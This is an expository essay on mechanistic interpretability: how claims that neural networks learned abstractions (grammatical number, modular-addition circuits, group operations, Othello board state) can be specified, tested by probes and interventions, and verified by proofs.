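# Whether the abstractions learned by neural networks can be given a checkable meaning

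## What it takes to say that a network has learned an abstraction

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training procedure adjusts them until the function does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The values the function computes between input and output are unlabelled numbers. Researchers nevertheless describe those numbers in everyday terms, saying that a network has learned "the board state", "truth" or "the subject of the sentence". Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by the computations inside them, depends heavily on such statements.

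An abstraction here is an internal variable of a network that keeps some distinctions between inputs and discards the rest. For example, a variable for grammatical number distinguishes "the dog" from "the dogs" but not from "the lamp". A network doesn't come with a list of its variables, so anyone who says that it has a particular variable needs to explain where it is, what values it takes and what result would show that the claim is wrong.

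### The parts of a network and the tools for examining them

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which are successive stages of computation with their own learned parameters. Any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes along the way is an activation. Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. In Pythia-70m, a small public language model with six layers, that vector has 512 entries, and one layer's work on it comes down to a sum:

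$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + a + m$$

Here $a$ comes from the attention part of the layer, the only part that moves information between tokens, and $m$ comes from a part that handles each token on its own.

Researchers in this field often use three tools. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. An intervention changes an internal value while the network runs, to test whether the output changes as predicted. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value.

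Probes are often linear because of an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode concepts as directions. If so, a state is a sum of concept vectors, and one can read off a concept by projecting the state onto its direction. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes some evidence for this hypothesis even in networks whose later layers are far from linear, but treats it as a constraint that particular findings can overturn.

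### Virtual and specified abstractions

Take the sentence "the model knows the subject is plural". It names a concept and says nothing about which states of the network realise it. Such an abstraction is virtual. A specified abstraction comes with its possible values, a rule that reads the value from the network's state, and a causal role that somebody can test. (Neither term is established usage. They are working terms, and they mark a difference that the literature's own vocabulary tends to blur.)

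Here is a first attempt at specifying the plural. Let $h$ be the activation at the subject noun after some particular layer, $w$ a direction in the same space and $\theta$ a threshold. The variable has two values:

$$N(h) = \begin{cases}\text{plural} & \text{if } w\cdot h > \theta\\ \text{singular} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the causal role, take the projection $c$ that the matching sentence of the other number would produce, and write it into the run:

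$$h' = h + (c - w\cdot h)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Now $w\cdot h' = c$, and every component of $h$ at right angles to $w$ is unchanged. The prediction is that the network will now continue "the men in the park" with "is" instead of "are". This can fail if, for example, the projections for singular and plural nouns overlap or the verb doesn't change.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, ran something very close to this test. They took their candidate directions from sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of entries from a large learned dictionary) and compared sentence pairs that differ only in number, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites". They kept a dictionary entry, or feature, only if its values on the two sets of sentences barely overlapped.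 Then they swapped its value within each pair and measured the model's preference for singular over plural verbs. They did this over 367 verb pairs, because "is" against "are" alone would have mixed number up with tense and other matters. With $B$ for that preference, the strength of a swap from plural to singular is

$$\frac{B_{\text{swapped}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

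which is 0 if nothing happens and 1 if the plural sentence now gets the verb preference of its singular twin. The table gives the strongest single feature on noun tokens in Pythia-70m and in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The main noun is "man" in "The man that the dog…"; the embedded noun is "dog".

| Model | Main noun, plural to singular | Main noun, singular to plural | Embedded noun, plural to singular | Embedded noun, singular to plural |
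|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first attempt was about half right. Some directions carry number, and moving along them changes the verb, but when the verb agrees with the main noun, a single feature closes only part of the gap. The variable is also asymmetric. Nearly all the noun features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found are high for plurals and low for singulars, and they conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, which linguists call a privative contrast. The swaps in Pythia and Gemma support this conclusion, since removing the plural mark works better than adding it. In Llama, adding it works better, so the privative reading there rests on the shortage of singular features rather than the size of the effects.

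Pythia also has eight separate features for a plural main noun, which divide the nouns by meaning. One is strongest on people and occupations, another on concrete objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third on words to do with art, learning and faith. These findings would not have contradicted the claim that "the model knows the subject is plural", which is compatible with one feature or eight, and with a symmetric variable or a lopsided one. The specified version of the claim could be tested and turned out to be wrong, and most of what we learned from the experiment was how it was wrong.

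### Which state of the network, and which state of the world

People who ask for the "physical meaning" of an abstraction may be asking about its realisation (which states of the network carry it) or its reference (which state of the world it stands for). A claim can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a clear failure of realisation. Setting a feature in Pythia's fifth layer high on the last word before the verb pushed the model strongly and consistently towards plural verbs, so the feature seemed to represent the number of the main subject. But without intervention, the feature's values follow the embedded noun. In "The men that the dog sees", they track "dog", though the coming verb has to agree with "men". It was clear what the feature was supposed to represent, but the hypothesis picked out the wrong state.

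*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the frog as an example of the opposite failure. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small moving dark spots and mediates the strike at prey. So we know, at least roughly, how the state is realised, but whether it stands for "frog food" or for "small moving objects" is still in dispute.

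John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that models people build by hand have the same problem. His example is a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which wets the pavement and makes it slippery. The mathematics makes no use of the words "rain" and "sprinkler". One could replace them with random strings, or use the same equations for a person's sleep and productivity, without changing the computation. A node labelled "tree" in such a model is therefore no better verified as a tree-detector than an unlabelled neuron that activates in response to trees. In the terms used here, the hand-built model's realisation is known, because the modeller can point to the node, but its reference is as unsettled as the neuron's.

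A reader's comment under the post objects that the title goes too far, because if one model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the smaller one more interpretable. That is fair, but it concerns how much there is to check, and the label is still not a check.

It is easy to say what a representation of grammatical number refers to, because number is a property of the sentence itself. Solinsky and Pakhomov rely on this when they define a feature's meaning by its place in the causal chain from prompt to output. They deny that a language model's words can refer to people or places at all. Harding likewise considers only properties of inputs and sets aside the question of how a model's states could come to be about the outside world. That question is harder to set aside when the claim is that a network represents planets or truth.

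### When a state counts as a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what separates a representation from a state that merely correlates with something. Harding turns three widely held criteria from that literature into tests on activations. For activations to represent a property, they must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

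Information is the easiest to test. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information they share is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$, where $H$ measures uncertainty. A probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy) is at least $H(Z\mid h)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the shared information. Suppose half the sentences have plural subjects, which makes $H(Z)$ one bit, and a probe reaches a loss of 0.2 bits on sentences it was not trained on. The activations then hold at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is plural.

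It is harder to show that the network uses the information. An experimenter can reduce the information about grammatical number, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance drops. But nobody knows how the later layers extract the number, so it is unclear exactly what to remove. Harding therefore requires an intervention that makes every successful probe less certain, provided that the probe is a plausible stand-in for the later layers, which in practice favours small and linear probes. It is also hard to remove only the number, because one vector carries many properties. Her example is BERT, an older language model, filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT may hold both the number of each noun and a parse of the sentence in the same activation. If an experimenter erases the number and also damages the parse, BERT will get the verb wrong, and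 the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the loss of number information was the cause.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a related requirement for whole explanations. An explanation's intermediate steps should closely match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, because two different algorithms can give the same output for every input.

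Misrepresentation is the contested criterion. Harding includes it because researchers often want to explain errors. If BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if BERT has a state that represents parts of speech and can do so incorrectly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves the criterion out. In his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. He objects to Harding's criterion using the example of a map of Toronto. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will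 serve a driver who keeps to them. Yetman argues that since a driver can fail with a correct representation and succeed with an incorrect one, neither correct representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks what would make an internal state a belief, also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes, though it keeps close counterparts of Harding's other two.

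Yetman's maps do show that error and failure are only loosely linked, but they don't address another reason for wanting the criterion, which is that a state that can never be wrong has no definite content. The possibility of error matters less for finding the state than for settling what it refers to. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we go by information alone, the region represents "a face or something face-like" and makes no mistakes. Its response to an outlet becomes an error only once somebody says that the region's job is to find people, and only then does the state stand for faces rather than for whatever sets it off.

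After a plural main noun, as in "The boys that the mother…", Pythia copies a plural feature onto the words of the following clause. This makes a plural verb more likely there, although "mother" needs a singular one. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from the last word, much of this effect went away. The feature is correct, since there are several boys, but later layers apply it to the wrong verb. Baker and colleagues call this misuse and count it as a further kind of misrepresentation.

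Baker and colleagues propose a series of notions of representation, ordered from weakest to strongest. Under the weakest, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. A stronger notion requires the information to be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could plausibly read. The retina's output contains the identity of every object in view, but in a form so tangled that extracting it takes much more processing. The strongest notion requires that the system actually use the state, which generally takes causal evidence to show. Baker and colleagues insist that the stronger notions are not more correct, only suited to different questions. They also report a small, informal poll at a 2024 conference, in which nobody said they used a stronger notion in their publications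 than in their own thinking, though some used a weaker one. The claim that a network has learned an abstraction and computes with it requires the strongest notion, and even then, as the frog example shows, proving that a state has a causal role does not settle what it represents.

### Three expectations and five questions

Some researchers expect different learners to converge. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done much to develop, holds that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, because only certain summary information about a thing is relevant to things far away from it. The related Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as networks grow more capable, their representations become more alike, even across images and text, and approach a shared model of reality. The marked plural in three separately trained models is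 only weak evidence of convergence, because all three learned from English text, and Solinsky and Pakhomov themselves suspect that the asymmetry comes from the input.

Others, including Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, doubt this and expect representation to be spread over the whole network, with no separate parts that anyone could name. Findings on grammatical number give some support to both views. For the longest test sentences, the circuit in Pythia, meaning the set of features and connections involved, was too complex to draw. But the larger models had fewer features for grammatical number than Pythia, with one clearly dominant.

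A more modest expectation is that partial descriptions will be enough for practical purposes. Baker and colleagues observe that engineers who adapt a trained network to a new task need only the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network ever used it.

Five questions, put to each case in turn, give these expectations something to be right or wrong about.

1. Is the form stated? A claim should give the possible values of the variable, the rule for reading them and the effect of changing them.
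2. Is it located? Another researcher should be able to take the layer, the token position and the direction, and compute the value.
3. Is it used? An intervention should change the output as predicted, and the variable should also take the right values when nobody intervenes. Pythia's misleading plural feature passed the former test and failed the latter.
4. Does it beat a random baseline and its rivals? Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the features that direct one attention head from the verb position back to the subject. Of 1,024 dictionary entries, 11.04% cut the connection by more than half when ablated, which sounds like a finding until one learns that 11.62% of random vectors did the same. They dropped that line of work. Rivals can be just as awkward: two of Pythia's plural-noun features behave almost identically in every circuit, and the authors suspect that their method split one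 feature in two.
5. Does it hold on new inputs? The plural feature that causes the trouble with "boys" and "mother" helps to choose the verb only when other words stand between it and the subject. Nobody who tested it on "The children play" alone would have found it.

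## A formula for modular addition inside a small transformer

The variable specified for the plural fitted Pythia only roughly, but researchers have written out the abstraction learned by a much smaller network as a formula. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113.

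The network receives the two numbers and an equals sign as three tokens, and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, or logit. Its answer is the one with the highest score. It has a residual stream of 128 entries, four attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and 512 neurons. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. The numbers enter as arbitrary labels, so at the start the network has no information about their order, such as that 5 comes after 4.

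### Adding by turning a circle

The network adds numbers the way a clock does, wrapping around so that the hour after 12 is 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by laying one length after another, so 112 + 1 runs off the end.

Let $p$ be the modulus, $k$ a whole number (the frequency) and $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The network first turns $a$ into the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ on a circle, and does the same with $b$. The two points lie at the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. Its attention heads and neurons then combine them by the school identities for the sum of two angles:

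$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights turn the result back by the angle of $c$, which is $\gamma = w_k c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

This equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. The score of $c$ is a weighted sum of these terms over a few frequencies.

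Take $p=7$, $a=3$, $b=5$ and the single frequency $k=1$, so that each step is a turn of about 51.4°. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give a cosine of about 0.62 and a sine of about 0.78, which is the point for 1. And 3 + 5 = 8 does leave 1 after division by 7. The scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
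| $\cos(w_1(8-c))$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the next best. With 113 numbers on the circle, the gap would be only $1-\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.0015, and a little noise could produce a wrong answer. Changing the frequency alone doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the numbers at the same 113 points in a different order, so two wrong answers are always next to the correct one.

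Each frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one, but these wrong answers differ between frequencies. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than the modulus of 113. At frequency 41, they are 11 away. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, its immediate neighbours about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

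### Checking the formula against the weights

Nanda and colleagues took the table that turns tokens into vectors and used a Fourier transform to break it down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores could be approximated using ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, leaving out less than 0.55 per cent of its norm. When they projected the neurons' activity onto these directions, they found the terms that the trigonometric identities require. For example, the two products for the cosine at frequency 14 should have equal and opposite coefficients, and the measured values were 44.6 and −43.6.

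Interventions were the harder test. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, and removing any other did no harm. Other changes kept or discarded whole parts of the proposed algorithm:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas of one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and scores | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
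| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Random guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing everything outside the formula slightly improves its performance. The fit isn't perfect, since 79 neurons don't follow a single frequency closely and the formula leaves 5 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained. Still, this is much stronger evidence than Solinsky and Pakhomov had for the plural, because the description leaves out nothing essential.

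The formula also helped explain something odd about the training. The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but kept failing the test questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed.

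For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising answers without using the circles. From 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which shows that the circles were forming even though the ordinary test loss hardly moved. The jump came between 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay (a pressure towards small weights during training) removed the memorised answers. Both measures can be computed only once the final frequencies are known, so they explain the jump after the fact. Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when a jump will happen.

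### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some don't multiply sines and cosines. They call the algorithm above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza", because it works inside the circle instead of along its rim.

The pizza algorithm starts with the same two points on the circle and takes their midpoint:

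$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the required angle, or directly opposite, so the network has to double the angle. Neurons can do this without multiplying. A ReLU neuron passes positive inputs on and turns negative ones into zero, two of them make an absolute value, and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ is then

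$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

In the example with 3 and 5, the midpoint lies 0.62 from the centre at an angle of 205.7°. Doubling that angle gives 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the angle that represents 1. The answer is correct, but all the scores are multiplied by 0.62, so the winning margin is 0.23 instead of the 0.38 that the clock gives for every pair. For 0 + 3, where the points lie almost opposite each other, the margin falls to 0.08.

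Zhong and colleagues tested this by isolating one circle at a time in a network whose attention they had fixed to a constant, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. With a single circle left, the network got 32.8 per cent of the questions right and failed at particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. The two responses should match in a network that uses the pizza formula, because the formula depends only on the average of the vectors. The similarity was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in a standard transformer, which behaved as the clock formula predicts.

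The boundary between these two kinds of network is fairly sharp. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and learned attention, and found that networks with more learned attention became clocks, while wider networks tended to become pizzas. Some networks were neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for numbers arranged in circles. The rest had lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. A formula that describes one network almost perfectly may therefore fail for another that was trained on the same data and is also perfectly accurate.

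Even the pizza account had a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling of the angle by trying every input, without explaining how the neurons do it. The paper's own explanation is that they carry out numerical integration. A suitable identity is

$$\int_0^{2\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(t-\varphi))\cos 2\varphi\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos 2t$$

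where each neuron supplies the integrand at one value of $\varphi$, and the output weights add the samples up.

### An approximate remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets share only one member in that range.

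The numbers modulo a prime such as 113 can't be divided into useful cosets, but a neuron can respond to a group that resembles a coset. If the right answer is 20, a neuron of frequency 14 that responds most strongly to 20 responds almost as strongly to 12 and 28, followed by 4 and 36. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. For a neuron of frequency 41, the near neighbours of 20 are 9 and 31 instead. Each frequency narrows the answer to a rough group, and only the right answer is near the middle of every group.

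They prove that, if neurons follow simple waves and frequencies are drawn at random, the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies of equal weight give the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 with probability at least one half. They trained transformers and plain networks with one to four layers and found the predicted logarithmic growth over a wide range of moduli. In the plain networks, fitted waves could replace the neurons in every layer without reducing accuracy. In the transformers, this held for the first layer, but later layers also needed terms in $a+b$.

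McCracken and colleagues renumber the inputs to compare neurons of different frequencies. Renumbering also matters for what the circle refers to. Suppose we rename every number $x$ as $14x$ modulo 113. Sums still come out right, because $14a + 14b = 14(a+b)$, and the circle of frequency 14 becomes an ordinary clock of frequency 1. With the same weights, the network adds equally well under 112 such namings, so the weights show that it adds modulo 113 but not which token means "one".

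The more abstract account covers more networks because it specifies less. It leaves open whether the network multiplies or averages, so we can't use it to predict that 0 + 3 will get a smaller score than 3 + 5. McCracken and colleagues have shown that the two algorithms have a common structure, but Zhong's tests still distinguish them. McCracken and colleagues also can't explain why a plain one-layer network learns every available frequency, while adding a trainable table of number vectors or another layer makes it learn only a handful.

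### Rival accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is one example of combining two members of a group. A group is a set whose members combine under rules like those of addition. The 120 ways of shuffling five items form a group in which the order of combination matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two shuffles into one and proposed an algorithm that would work for any group.

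The algorithm Chughtai and colleagues describe uses representations in the mathematical sense, which assign each member $g$ of the group a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining members. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case. In a network trained on shuffles of five items, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. The learned representations varied between training runs, and Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general principle but not the particular circuits.

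In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and disagreed. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number recording whether a shuffle is odd or even. Nearly every neuron took a few fixed values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In their example, a neuron gives the left and right shuffles each one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then adds the two values. The sum is zero exactly when the combined shuffle puts item 5 in first place. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of an item with a place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

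The scores couldn't settle the dispute because, as Stander and colleagues show, the number of cosets two shuffles share also correlates with the trace. A network that counts cosets would therefore produce scores similar to those of one that multiplies matrices. They turned to interventions whose results only their account predicts. If all that matters is whether the two contributions cancel, flipping the sign of both should preserve accuracy, while flipping only one should destroy it. Across 128 networks, average accuracy was 100 per cent with both signs flipped and 0 with one flipped. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which keeps the negative sums that ReLU discards, even lowered the loss.

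### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation can pass an intervention test and still be incomplete. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) suggests using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A checking program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a number that never exceeds the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A program that always returns 0 meets this condition but is useless. At the other extreme, running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, but is impossible for any realistic task.

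A good explanation can shorten the proof that a network answers correctly. For addition modulo 113, suppose an ideal network follows the formula with five equal weights. Its scores depend only on $a+b-c$, so checking the 112 values that correspond to wrong answers covers all 12,769 questions and shows that the right answer always leads by at least 2.4. If we can also prove that each of the real network's scores differs from the ideal score by less than 1.2, the real network must be right every time. An explanation that overlooks the symmetry makes the proof longer because more cases need checking. One that describes the weights poorly gives a looser bound on the network's accuracy because the real network differs more from the ideal one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, regardless of where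 the explanation came from.

Gross and colleagues used explanations of how a model works to prove bounds on its performance. They tested this on one-layer transformers that have attention but no neurons and pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding a model better led to shorter proofs, and the tightness of the bound measured the quality of the explanation.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then applied it to the dispute about shuffles. They found that the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues rearrange a small set of vectors, a structure both earlier groups had missed. For five-item shuffles, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors and stays at zero when the two shuffles bring the pair together. This is the cancellation that Stander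 and colleagues had seen, so the representations and the cosets were parts of the same mechanism.

Wu and colleagues used this account to derive a checking program that runs three times faster than trying every input and guarantees at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their networks. They could get no useful bound from the two earlier explanations alone, although Stander and colleagues had described their network as completely reverse engineered. That counts against the earlier accounts but doesn't refute them, since a weak bound can come from a clumsy proof as well as from a bad explanation. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the proof or the explanation is at fault for the 55 per cent of networks where Wu's own bound fell below 95 per cent.

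The main obstacle to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Real weights differ from any simple description by small, patternless amounts. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these errors all favour the wrong answer, and the allowances accumulate at each step of the computation until the bound is useless. The proofs for modular addition and for shuffles do deal with neurons, which the first ones didn't, but they cover only single-layer networks with somewhat more than ten thousand possible inputs. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how the errors typically behave instead of bounding the worst case. Such estimates might extend to larger networks, but they would no longer rule out that the explanation is wrong about rare inputs.

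## The board state inside Othello-GPT

The formula for modular addition explains nearly everything a tiny network does. In larger networks, nobody can write out the full computation, so researchers usually look for one variable inside it. A much-studied example is Othello-GPT, a transformer with about 25 million parameters. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. They wanted to know whether a network that sees only moves learns to keep track of the board.

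In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold white discs, and D4 holds a black one, Black may play A4, which turns B4 and C4 black. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, which depend on the whole history of the game.

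Othello-GPT's only input is the list of moves in a game, with each move given as a token for one of the 60 squares on which a player can move. The tokens' vectors start out random, so they contain no information about which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top choice of the copy trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. They also trained a copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent, which is too low to be explained by memorising games.

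### Reading the squares with a probe

The variable in question has 64 parts, one for each square, and each part can be black, white or empty. A linear probe for one square takes the 512-entry activation $x$ at the latest move and turns it into three probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

$W$ has one row for each possible value, and softmax converts the three resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $W$ to make the correct value more probable, and leaves the network itself alone. A nonlinear probe has a layer of neurons in between:

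$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$$

Li and colleagues trained both kinds on 80 per cent of their positions and tested them on the rest. These are the error rates at the best layer of each network:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. A probe can do better even on the untrained network, because the network's activations retain some information about earlier moves, and a square stays occupied once somebody has played on it. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours on the others at random would be wrong about 24 per cent of the time, which is close to all three results for linear probes. The linear probes therefore recovered little more than which squares were occupied.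 The nonlinear probes also recovered the colours, but only in the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

### Mine and yours

The nonlinear part of that conclusion lasted about a year. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the synthetic network and changed only the labels. Instead of "black, white, empty", they trained a linear probe to predict "mine, yours, empty", where "mine" is the colour of the player whose turn it is. At the best layer, its accuracy was 99.6 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a linear probe with the old labels. (Their untrained baseline is less informative than the earlier one. It reaches 37 per cent at most, which is worse than always answering "empty".)

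A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $t$ be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's, let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

$$c = t\,m$$

Suppose the activations contain $t$ and $m$ along two directions. A linear probe for colour would need weights $a$, $b$ and $d$ that make $at+bm+d$ positive whenever $c$ is 1 and negative whenever it is −1. The two black cases require $a+b+d>0$ and $-a-b+d>0$, which add up to $d>0$. The two white cases require $a-b+d<0$ and $-a+b+d<0$, which add up to $d<0$, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. A nonlinear probe can compute colour because $c=|t+m|-1$ and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. If the network stores the board this way, the nonlinear probe was itself converting "mine and yours" into "black and white".

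The relative coding also suits the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

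Someone who had used only linear probes, and only for the colours of the pieces, would have reported that the network barely tracks the board. Finding the abstraction depended on choosing the right variable, and Nanda and colleagues call the danger of choosing the wrong one "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two bodies. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and squared distance may be the more natural variable.

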